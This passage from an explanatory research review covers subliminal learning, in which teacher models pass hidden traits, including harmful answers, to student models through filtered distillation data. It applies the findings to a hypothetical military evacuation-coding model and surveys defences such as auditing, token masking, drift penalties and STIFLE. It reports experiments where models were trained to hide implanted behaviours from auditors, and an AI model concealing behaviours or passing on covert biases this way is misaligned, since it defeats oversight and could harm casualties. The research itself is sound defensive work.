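Here *x* is a request for numbers, *h* is the model's activations, and the average runs over many requests. The first vector is the shift that the instruction causes in the teacher. The second is the shift that training causes in the student, with a neutral instruction in both cases. The student's shift grew more similar to the teacher's during training. In control students, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

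Similarity alone doesn't show that the direction causes the trait, so Blank and colleagues ran two tests on both vectors. They added each vector to see whether it was *sufficient* to produce the trait without the usual cause, and removed it to see whether it was *necessary*, in which case the trait should disappear.

| Vector | Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Sufficiency | Added it to the original model, without training | The model expressed the trait much more often |
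| Student's | Necessity | Reset the trained student to the original model's values along this direction | Over half of the trait disappeared |
| Teacher's | Sufficiency | Used it instead of the instruction while the teacher wrote numbers | New students acquired the trait |
| Teacher's | Necessity | Removed it while the teacher wrote numbers, but kept the instruction | New students acquired almost none of it |

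The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or reworded ordinary text. A teacher that had learned its preference from 400 questions and answers, instead of from an instruction, passed on a weaker preference to its students, and removing the direction eliminated over 80% of it.

This account can also explain why some traits pass to students more readily than others. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how often the original model named the animal when they steered it toward that animal, and how often a trained student did. The correlation was 0.75, though with so few animals the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed to students. Steering worked well for peacocks, but that preference passed only after longer training.

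Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared when they controlled for the strength of each teacher's preference. How well steering works for a trait may therefore partly measure how strong the trait is in the teacher.

Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict more directly with the account. They compared teachers given an instruction with teachers given a steering vector. Students of steered teachers imitated the vector at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of instructed teachers did not, although they acquired the preference about as well or better. Hadley and Gultepe were not measuring the same thing as Blank and colleagues, since they derived their vectors from requests to talk about each animal, not from the instruction. But they also froze the student and trained only a steering vector on the instructed teachers' numbers, and this failed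 to pass on the preference. They tried this at only one layer in each of two models. Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each test, which makes a positive result easier to find.

Blank and colleagues don't claim to explain the effect completely. In Qwen, adding the student's vector to the original model didn't reproduce the full preference for cats. The account also fails for the digit network, where students that could learn only a fixed shift stayed close to 10% accuracy. The team found the effect mainly in students trained with low-rank adapters and a particular kind of optimizer, and other researchers dispute that either is necessary.

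Other evidence favours some kind of shared direction. Amjith and colleagues found that a constant part of the student's change accounts for much of the shift in how their system represents images. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 favourite colours, reports that students often became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's favourite, as well as the favourite itself. There would be no reason to expect this if the links between numbers and words were purely accidental.

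These accounts are partly compatible. A teacher's shifted activations could change its choice at a few positions, coupled tokens could make some of those choices more likely than others, and the shared weights would let the student reverse the process. The evidence for the steering vector is strongest in instructed Qwen models, and it is too early to assume the same mechanism operates in every model.

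### Why reading the data doesn't reveal the trait

Besides filtering out words, Blank and colleagues had another language model check each list for anything that might suggest cats, such as nine lives, the hours a cat sleeps, or the computer codes for the letters C, A and T. The students still acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues showed a model hundreds or thousands of the lists in a prompt, and it couldn't name the animal. Hadley and Gultepe examined the original model's activations as it read the lists and found no trace of the animal.

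One reason a reader can miss the trait is that each list contains very little of the signal. The reader judges one list at a time, while training adds up thousands of small effects. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list by how much more likely it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. A list's score had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 with its effect on the student in one training step. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's total shift.

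Statistics on the whole data set don't solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 lists contain 100,000 numbers in total, drawn evenly from 1,000 possibilities, so each number appears about 100 times. If the teacher's trait makes 087 appear 120 times, more than 20 other numbers will probably appear at least that often by chance. Even an inspector who identified 087 would not know that it was linked to owls, because that link exists only in the model's weights.

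An inspector would also have to check data that the teacher selected but did not write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased model selects existing examples that it scores highly. Students trained on these examples can acquire the model's bias, even if people wrote all of them.

### What animal preferences imply for a military student

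Most of the traits in these experiments are favourite animals, colours, trees or emotions. A few are styles of speech, and the same procedure has also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers. An evacuation student with a fixed output layer can't name a favourite animal, and such a preference would be harmless. A dangerous trait would affect which of the permitted codes it chooses. For instance, it might tend to rate wounded prisoners as less urgent than the force's own soldiers. None of these experiments tested a trait of that kind.

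However, they give little reason to think such a trait couldn't pass. The argument from shared weights applies to any change in the teacher, and in the digit experiment an entire skill passed. If Blank and colleagues are right, the traits most likely to pass are those the model represents strongly, and a general model may well represent nationality or urgency at least as strongly as it does cats.

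The size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to what a force should expect. The researchers told their teachers to think about one animal all the time, and a bias picked up by accident would probably be weaker. In Tang and colleagues' number experiments, teachers with weaker preferences generally passed on less. An opponent who tampered with a teacher, though, could make the trait as strong as they liked. However, a student much smaller than its teacher can't have the same starting weights, and the evidence about transfer between different models is mixed.

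The form of the training data also affects how much of a trait can pass to the student. If soldiers wrote the messages and the teacher supplied only the codes, the trait can affect only the teacher's errors and its choices on messages that medics could reasonably code in two ways. When a message has one correct code and the teacher gives it, a teacher without the trait would have given the same code, so the label contains no information about the trait. If the teacher also wrote the messages, the trait could affect any word in them. Soft labels also reveal more about the teacher than single codes do, even when the teacher's first choice is correct.

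A narrow student may also show an inherited trait more consistently than a general one. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the model as ChatGPT. With the same instruction, the student named the wolf in 98% of answers. With no instruction, the figure was 13%, and with Qwen's usual instruction it was 1%, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A general assistant works under many different instructions, but a military student would normally keep the instructions it was trained with. Testers who changed them to ask about the student's preferences could therefore miss a trait that appears under the conditions in which soldiers would use it.

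## Which teachers, students and training methods pass traits on

Developers can't remove a trait they don't know their teacher has, but they can choose how closely the student is related to the teacher, whether it learns from text or from probabilities, and whether training changes all its weights or only a small adapter. Researchers have tested each choice, mostly with language models that acquire a favourite animal. Some results conflict, and differences in models and measures only partly explain why.

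### The same base model or a different one

According to the argument from shared weights, a trait should pass reliably only between models that start from the same weights. The original experiments supported this, since traits did not pass through number lists between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues tested the argument in more detail on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open language models that include versions differing in only one respect. Two Pythia models may start pretraining with the same random weights but read the training text in a different order, or start with different weights and read the text in the same order. Either way, their weights differ by the end of pretraining. A teacher and a student therefore have the same weights when distillation begins only if both are made from the same finished model.

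The researchers trained each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with one animal. The rest followed the usual number experiment, with 10,000 answers for each student and a set of control students. Pythia and OLMo are base models, which continue text rather than answer questions, so the researchers measured the probability that each student assigned to the animal's name as the next word.

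They repeated this thousands of times with different training settings and counted the runs in which the student's probability exceeded that of every control student. If the teacher's preference had no effect, probably no more than about 2 to 6% of runs would pass this test. The gain is the difference in probability between a student and its matched control, in percentage points. The median covers only the runs that passed, so a typical run gained less.

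| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
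| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 million weights and Pythia with 410 million | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Choosing a different base model therefore greatly reduces transfer but does not rule it out. Among the successful Pythia runs in which both initial weights and text order differed, 5% still gained at least 9.4 points, and one run gained 61.1. Sharing the initial random weights made transfer more common in Pythia but made no visible difference in OLMo. However, the OLMo models were trained on different collections of text, rather than on the same text in a different order.

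These results come from very small models with one-word preferences. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who monitors the student's accuracy would therefore probably stop earlier. In OLMo, however, the same kind of training barely reduced the students' ability to predict ordinary text.

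Developers may also misjudge how closely two models are related. Tang and colleagues found that three published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had all started from the same ones. They also retrained the smaller Pythia model on different hardware, using its original initial weights and text order. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on text in different orders. For trait transfer, then, a model retrained the same way isn't equivalent to the original file.

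A teacher that passes little to a copy of itself may pass more to another student. Tang and colleagues took published versions of one Pythia model from successive stages of its pretraining and used each as both teacher and student. The version from step 85,000 passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to a copy of itself. Being an effective teacher and being a receptive student were largely separate properties, so to find out what a teacher passes on, a developer has to test it with the student's own base model.

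Blank and colleagues argue that a trait can't pass between unrelated models because each represents it by a different direction in its activations. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits from Qwen and OLMo, and checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text that the other model had written when given the same trait. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. This supports their explanation, but they didn't train either model as a student on the other's numbers in this test. Tang and colleagues didn't try pairing Qwen with OLMo either, and their Pythia and OLMo models split text into tokens in similar ways, which may make transfer easier.

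The two teams therefore disagree about whether transfer requires the same model, and Tang and colleagues have direct evidence on that point. Both teams agree that transfer through numbers is much stronger when the teacher and student are the same model. Ordinary text may behave differently. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through text, even though the researchers had removed explicit references to those preferences. Evacuation messages written by a teacher would be more like that text than like number lists.

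### An adapter or full training

The rank of a low-rank adapter sets how many weights it adds to the frozen model. Nief and colleagues trained the seven-billion-weight Qwen model with adapters of many ranks and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
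|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with full training, which changes every weight. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of adapters. But they list only one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and describe no search for a better one. A rate that works well for a small adapter may work poorly for a large one and even worse for full training.

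The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, makes it harder to tell when traits pass on. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the step for each weight separately, and most language model developers use one of these two. The three teams report different combinations of results.

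| Training method | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, Adam or AdamW | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Adapter, plain SGD | Transfer | None | Transfer |
| All weights, Adam or AdamW | None | None | None |
| All weights, plain SGD | Not reported | None | Transfer, but weaker |

The teams agree on the third row, which matters most in practice. Tang and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each of two animals, so a poorly chosen rate probably doesn't explain their result. Full training with a standard optimizer on about 10,000 examples therefore seems to carry less risk than training an adapter. More data may change this. Tang and colleagues cite Lawrence Feng, who found transfer under full training only with far more examples. They also cite George Morgulis and John Hewitt, who found it with Adam when the teacher's bias came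 from a steering vector added to its activations. Adapters make transfer easier, but it can happen without them.

Nief and colleagues found transfer with plain SGD in the same Qwen model where Blank and colleagues found none. Tang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their experiments, SGD needed a learning rate several hundred times higher than AdamW did, and at lower rates a student would seem immune. But Blank and colleagues' SGD students had learned to predict the numbers about as well as their other students, so their training hadn't stalled. Blank and colleagues also couldn't reproduce another team's positive result. They attribute the failure to a few weights with very large gradients that mask the trait's weak signal. Developers have no good reason to adopt plain SGD as a safeguard, and few would train a language model with it anyway.

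The results for Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, conflict too. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer with three animals, whereas Blank and colleagues report transfer with adapters. The two teams scaled their adapters differently and did not test all the same traits, which may explain the conflict.

Whether a student picks up a trait also depends partly on chance. When Nief and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the results depended much more on which answers the teacher happened to generate than on randomness in the student's training. One unaffected student is therefore weak evidence that its teacher is harmless, because another data set from the same teacher might pass on the trait. Developers would have to generate several data sets from the teacher, since training more students on the same one wouldn't solve this problem.

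### Text or probabilities

The number experiments use hard labels, but Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own text. To give the teachers a preference more naturally, they trained them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. The student continued 20,000 openings of ordinary documents, and a program excluded every continuation that mentioned an animal. Control students learned from teachers trained on similar documents that didn't mention animals.

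Transfer was more consistent than with numbers and took fewer training steps. Every student gave "bear" a higher probability than its control did, in all four combinations of same or different initial weights and text order. Students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. The preference also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of training on 20,000.

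Much of this transfer was less hidden than it looks. The training text never named a bear, but at every position the student was graded partly on matching the teacher's probability for the word "bear". To test this effect, the researchers used a version of the training method that keeps only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, and excluded 43 tokens for forms of ten animal names from the calculation. Transfer within one model fell sharply, though not to zero. Almost none remained from the smaller Pythia model to the one with 410 million weights. This would also explain why the two models need not be related, since "bear" is the same token for both, whereas an accidental link between bears and certain numbers exists only in one model's weights.

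Developers often store only the most likely tokens to save space, but keeping 5 to 30 tokens per position led to more transfer of traits than keeping all of them.

The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. This is mildly reassuring, because distillation normally runs from large models to small ones. However, the result covers only one preference and one very weak student, and a Pythia teacher with 6.9 billion weights did affect smaller models. Unrelated teachers were not reliably safer either, since in 13 of the 30 pairs the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

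The strength of a teacher's own preference also didn't by itself determine how much of it the student picked up. Moving the remarks about bears from the end of each training document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but it passed on much less of the bias. A developer who measures a bias in two teachers can't assume that the less biased one will affect the student less.

Misconduct can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for bears. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Each student started as a copy of its teacher's well-behaved original and trained on harmless material. For students that learned from the teacher's writing, another language model first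 removed any harmful answers. The researchers then counted how often each student gave answers that a language model judged coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

The table gives the rates for Llama, averaged over four teachers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| What the student learned from | Varied prompts on many topics | Mathematics problems |
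|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student's text, graded by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's text, with its probabilities for all tokens | 71.5% | 28.0% or 31.8% |

(The paper gives both of the last two figures for what appears to be the same test.)

On-policy distillation passed on harmful behaviour even though the student never saw text written by the teacher. The teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student chose. A filter that removed harmful student answers during training discarded 15 to 20% of the samples, but after three rounds the students were as harmful as students trained without it.

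With varied prompts, training on the teacher's text passed on less than training on its probabilities. There was no difference between text and on-policy training when the prompts were about mathematics. The mathematics results are better evidence of hidden transfer, because a filtered answer about money or health can still contain slightly bad advice, while the solution to an equation leaves little room for it. Students trained on mathematics saw over six times as many examples per round as those trained on varied prompts but ended up much less harmful, so the subject of the training data mattered more than the amount.

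In another test, the students learned the harmful teacher's probabilities (soft labels) for each token of the problem set's own correct solutions, which no model had written for the experiment. Their rate was 21.8%, more than three times the original model's. Inputs and answers written by people therefore don't protect a student if the teacher supplies soft labels for them. All these students shared their teacher's base model and were trained with adapters, the combination that produced the strongest effects in other experiments.

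If the evacuation student learned from soft labels, a bias in the teacher against wounded prisoners could pass to it directly, because the bias would change the code probabilities that the student learns.

### Where an inherited trait appears

Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues studied where this happens by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Bad behaviour spread more easily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic.

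The same pattern passed from teacher to student. An experiment tested whether the pattern came from the teacher or from the training text by having one harmful model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. The table shows how often students of Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers.

| Teacher's harmful task | Who wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Finance tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
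|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | The teacher | 65.2% | 45.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | The sports model | 61.5% | 42.8% | 76.0% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | The medical model | 5.0% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | The teacher | 8.5% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

Changing the teacher moved the rates by up to 60 points, compared with at most 5 for changing the writer. The high figures for medical advice show that the tasks aren't sharply separated. Tutoring and advice affected each other strongly, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

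This suggests how to choose a teacher for the evacuation student. The student turns a description into codes, so the teacher's faults in other coding tasks, such as supply requests or damage reports, may be more relevant than its answers to medical questions. In an artificial language built to control these factors, harmful behaviour also spread further across topics when the model had learned the task well. A student that is very good at its one function may therefore show an inherited fault throughout that function.

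The student may also acquire a slightly different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probabilities that several models gave to 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher told to favour emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" more than for "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite still ranked first in a quarter of cases, compared with one in thirty if the ranking had been random. Gains were higher among related answers in all 30 set-ups, which included cities, animals and several kinds of training data. Each teacher and student shared a base model and used rank-8 adapters.

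Testers who look only for the teacher's exact trait could miss most of the effect. If the teacher underrates wounded prisoners, testers should also compare the student's codes for civilians and allied soldiers, although no experiment has yet shown that such biases spread in the same way as colours.

The instruction given with a request affects whether a trait appears. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students with rank-32 adapters named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested under the instruction used in training, which identifies the model as Qwen. With an empty instruction, they named it in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. Even that small increase may not come from the teacher, because students trained under another instruction scored almost the same with an empty one. Qwen may just name wolves more often when it has no instruction.

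Changing the context can strengthen a trait instead of weakening it. Students of a teacher that favoured owls named the owl in up to 21% of answers under the training instruction, but in up to 58% when the researchers moved the same words into the user's message. Rewording a finished student's instructions therefore can't be relied on to suppress a trait, and it could bring out one that earlier tests had missed.

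Traits can also move between kinds of data, as they did from numbers to drawings in the experiment by Amjith and colleagues. *Cross-Trait Transfer* reports that Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, acquires preferences from number lists, though the experiment tested it only with text. Drawing an animal is a different task from recognising a ship, so neither result shows that a ship recogniser would misread images. But both experiments used systems in which language and images share part of a model. If developers build a ship recogniser from such a model and first fine-tune it on a teacher's written reports, those reports could affect how it handles images, and inspecting the images alone wouldn't reveal the cause.

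A small classifier that starts from random weights and sees only ship images has no language component through which this could happen. It can still learn a bias directly from soft labels. If the teacher overestimates the probability that a grey-hulled ship is a warship, the student will learn to do the same, whether or not the two models are related.

### What each choice does to the risk

Some of the safer choices have drawbacks. A student learns less per example from hard labels than from soft ones, and training all the weights takes more memory than training an adapter. These drawbacks are small for the evacuation student. Its developers could start from a small language model of a different family from the teacher, use messages that soldiers wrote, keep only the codes the teacher chose, and train all the weights. Training without the teacher's probabilities would probably reduce accuracy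 more for a student that writes long text.

The directions in the table come mostly from tests of models' preferences for animals and from one study of harmful answers. They give little indication of how large the effect would be for a trait that matters to a military force.

| Design choice | Direction of the risk | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different base model from the teacher's | Much lower with number lists, no reliable reduction with on-policy probabilities | Occasional large transfers between different models |
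| Retraining a model by the same recipe instead of using the same file | Lower | One small model |
| Teacher's text or codes instead of its probabilities | Lower with varied prompts, about equal to on-policy training with mathematics | Shared base models only in the study of harmful answers |
| Storing only the teacher's most likely tokens | Higher | Tested on very small models |
| Removing tokens unrelated to the function from training | Lower | Helps only if the trait would pass through those tokens |
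| Full training instead of an adapter | Lower with a standard optimizer and about 10,000 examples | Transfer reported with more data, or when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector |
| Very low or very high adapter rank | Often lower | The riskiest rank differs from trait to trait |
| Plain SGD instead of AdamW | Unclear | Conflicting results on the same model |
| Training material that leaves little room for the trait | Lower | Harmful behaviour still rose well above the original rate |
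| Text written by people, with the teacher's soft labels | Slightly lower than with the teacher's text | One test, on mathematics |
| Teacher with faults in the same task as the student's | Higher | Some tasks affect each other strongly |
| Same instructions in use as in training | Usually higher | Some traits grew stronger when the context changed |

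## Finding and preventing inherited traits before use

Choosing an unrelated base model and training on codes instead of probabilities makes inheritance less likely, but it doesn't show whether a particular student has inherited an unwanted trait. Developers can search the teacher before training, restrict what the student learns during training, and examine the student afterwards. Most of these methods work only for a trait that someone has already named. This is a serious limit because, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* points out, a developer who knew which trait to suspect could simply test for it.

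### Before training: the teacher and its history

The teacher is the best place to search for unknown traits because an auditor can ask it about anything and read its answers, whereas the evacuation student returns only codes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 56 language models built for practising such searches. The researchers implanted a hidden behaviour in each model, trained the models not to confess it, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers, particularly those that have other models write varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. A force that can reach its teacher only through a text interface can therefore still use the kind of tools that worked best. The agent's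 success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and better training against confession made the behaviour harder to find.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method that fine-tunes only a limited number of weights. The researchers screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in over half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The method detected the hidden behaviour in all seven, but with so few models, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 65%. The six excluded models had behaviour that was weak or hard to tell from normal, and a teacher that has picked up a bias by accident may be more like them.

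For the evacuation student, auditors should concentrate on how the teacher assigns urgency codes. They can give the teacher many descriptions of the same wounds, changing only who the patient is, and compare the codes. This test can miss a bias that depends on something the auditors didn't vary.

The developers should also record the exact files, suppliers and training data of both the teacher and the student's base model, and any other models that wrote part of that data. The record can show that the two models share an ancestor, or that someone later found a fault in one of them. It will omit anything the suppliers didn't know or didn't disclose, and published records are sometimes wrong, as with the Pythia models that turned out to share their initial weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* still relies on such records for conditional traits, which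 appear only in certain circumstances, because its detector doesn't cover them.

Replacing the teacher's codes with medics' codes removes the teacher's influence on those messages, provided the student doesn't also learn the teacher's probabilities for them. If medics can code only some of the messages, they should start with the ambiguous ones, where a trait can most affect the teacher's choice. The medics' codes can't correct a trait in the base model, and they may contain the medics' own biases.

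Developers can't rely on cleaning up the remaining teacher text. Liu and colleagues cite research in which some deliberately altered data kept its effect after filtering and paraphrasing.

### During training: leaving out the tokens that carry the signal

If a few tokens carry most of a trait, developers can mask them. The student still reads a masked token, but training doesn't teach it to predict that token. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding these tokens, using three models with 1 to 7 billion weights and three favourite animals for each model.

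One method uses divergence tokens, the tokens on which differently biased teachers disagree, which make up about 10% of the data. The other methods use gradients to estimate how strongly each token pushes the student towards naming the animal. To test each method, the researchers trained one student on the tokens the method ranked highest and another on those it ranked lowest. They then scored the difference between the two students on a scale where 0 is no difference and 1 is the difference between a fully trained student and an untrained one.

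Divergence tokens generally worked best. The best gradient method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30, depending on the model and animal. It was less reliable at picking out entire lists of numbers, and its score there was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations. Two simpler gradient methods had no significant effect in over a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another.

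All these methods require developers to suspect a particular trait. Divergence tokens require extra teachers that differ in that trait, and the gradient methods require sample answers that show it. The evacuation student also has no long answers to mask. Its developers could instead run two unrelated teachers on the same messages and have medics code the messages on which the teachers disagree. This doesn't require a suspected trait, but it misses any bias that both teachers share.

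### During training: limiting drift towards a known trait

In a September 2026 study, Liu and colleagues measured how the signal is spread over the teacher's answers. For each token, they calculated the preference gap, which is how much more probable the token is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. The five tokens with the largest gaps in each answer accounted for an average of 71% of the total when the trait was a tendency to give malicious answers, and 67% when it was a preference for owls.

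The answers averaged roughly 40 tokens, so the top five positions made up about an eighth of each answer. Picking out the largest values always produces some concentration, and the top five would account for about 30% even if the gaps followed a normal distribution. The measured share is over twice that, which supports the idea that a few positions matter most.

Their countermeasure leaves the data alone and limits the student's movement towards the trait. Before training, the developers write a set of questions with fixed answers, some of which express the trait. They measure how the original model's probabilities for these answers change under biased and neutral instructions, and reduce the result to a single score. During training, software recalculates the student's score every five steps and adds a penalty if it has moved too far:

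Loss = ordinary loss + *λ* · [max(0, *d* − *h*)² + max(0, −*h* − *d*)²]

Here *d* is the change in the score since training began, *h* is the largest change the developers tolerate, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 × 1.5² ≈ 0.11 for a student whose score has changed by 2. If the score has changed by less than 0.5, the penalty is zero and the student trains as usual.

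The table shows how often students expressed the trait. The last column compares their accuracy at continuing number lists with that of ordinary students.

| Trait and model | Before training | Ordinary training | With the limit | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, Qwen | 0.0% | 29.55% | 6.45% | 0.00 |
| Owl, Qwen | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.08 |
| Whale, Qwen | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.12 |
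| Dog, Qwen | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.10 |
| Owl, Llama | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.34 |

A more general penalty, which discourages any change in the model's outputs, reduced malicious answers to 3.6% but lowered accuracy by 12 points. The limit also worked on two traits at once, reducing malicious answers from 43% to zero and the owl preference from 21% to 2% in students of a teacher that had both.

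These are averages of three runs that varied widely. The ordinary owl students, for example, had a standard deviation of 16 points. The drop of about four points on Llama is also too large for many uses.

One of the study's controls complicates the explanation. In a separate set of runs, ordinary students named the owl in 15.4% of answers, and the limit reduced this to 2.0%. A limit on an unrelated direction had little effect (13.0%), but one built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled worked almost as well as the correct one (2.6%). A rough guess at the trait may be enough, which would help developers who know only the general area. The result may also mean the method works partly for a reason other than the one proposed.

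Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large or unknown sets of traits remain an open problem, and that the student might get around the limit with longer training. Testers also need new questions to check whether the limit worked, because the student has already trained against the ones that define it.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also mentions inoculation prompting, in which the student's training examples include the instruction that produces the trait. Because the instruction can account for the unusual answers, training is less likely to change how the student behaves when the instruction is absent. This method, too, requires someone to know what the trait is.

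### After training: the control student

The simplest check on a finished student is to compare it with a control student whose teacher lacks the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used such controls to test preferences for animals, actors and politicians. When asked for a favourite politician, a Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for a student whose teacher favoured him.

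Comparing the two data sets would have missed this kind of difference. A statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing one biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

Comparison with the control students also revealed changes that nobody was looking for. Among Qwen students trained for an animal preference, the share of answers that just named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99% to 50%. Students trained for a political preference became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. Some students moved away from the teacher's preference, naming elephants, dogs or tigers less often than the controls did. Testers should therefore look for differences in either direction, and in behaviours beyond the one they suspect.

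This check needs a teacher without the trait, but developers who don't know what the trait is can't be sure which teacher lacks it. They can use a teacher from another provider, but a difference between the students won't show which teacher caused it, and the comparison will miss any trait that both teachers have. The students may also differ only because one teacher is better at the task.

### After training: the exact conditions of use

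Testers should use the student's final file with the same instruction and message format that soldiers will use, because a small change can hide a trait. Nief and colleagues studied students trained under an instruction that begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When the researchers switched off the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen", most of the students' inherited preference vanished. A tester who shortens the instruction could easily hide a trait by accident.

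Some traits appear only outside normal conditions, so testers should also test the model under other conditions. These tests can't replace tests under normal conditions.

### After training: examining the weights

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method that doesn't require developers to know what the trait is. The teacher generates data for several unrelated tasks, and the developers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each task's data. Each task changes the weights differently, but a trait should change them in much the same way every time, so STIFLE looks for the change that is most consistent across the copies.

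Suppose there are three tasks. Along one direction in the weights, the copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and along another by 2, 6 and 10. The first is the trait and the second is a skill that the tasks use to different degrees. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average mostly reflects the skill. STIFLE divides each average by its variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. The results are 50 and 0.56, so the trait now dominates. With many directions that overlap, the general formula is

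*u* = *S*<sup>−1</sup> *m*

where *m* is the average change in weights, *S* records how the changes vary together across tasks, and *u*, after scaling to length 1, is the estimated direction of the trait.

The researchers tested this on ten tasks with a Qwen model, estimating the direction from nine tasks and removing it from the copy trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount suppressed preferences for animals such as owls and butterflies, with almost no effect on the task. When they changed the weights much further along the same line, the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An examiner could use this method to identify a trait they hadn't suspected.

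STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The experiments tested only animal preferences, using one model and one adapter size, and the teacher had the same instruction in every task. STIFLE would miss a trait that varies between tasks. The researchers argue that such a trait is mostly harmless because the student won't show it reliably. This may be true for a general assistant, but not for a student with one function. If an evacuation student is biased only when it grades casualties, that bias would still affect everything it does.

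The method also works best when the student and teacher share a base model, which is when the risk is greatest. A force that has chosen an unrelated base model for the student could still use STIFLE to audit the teacher by fine-tuning copies of the teacher's base model, but it would need access to that model's weights.

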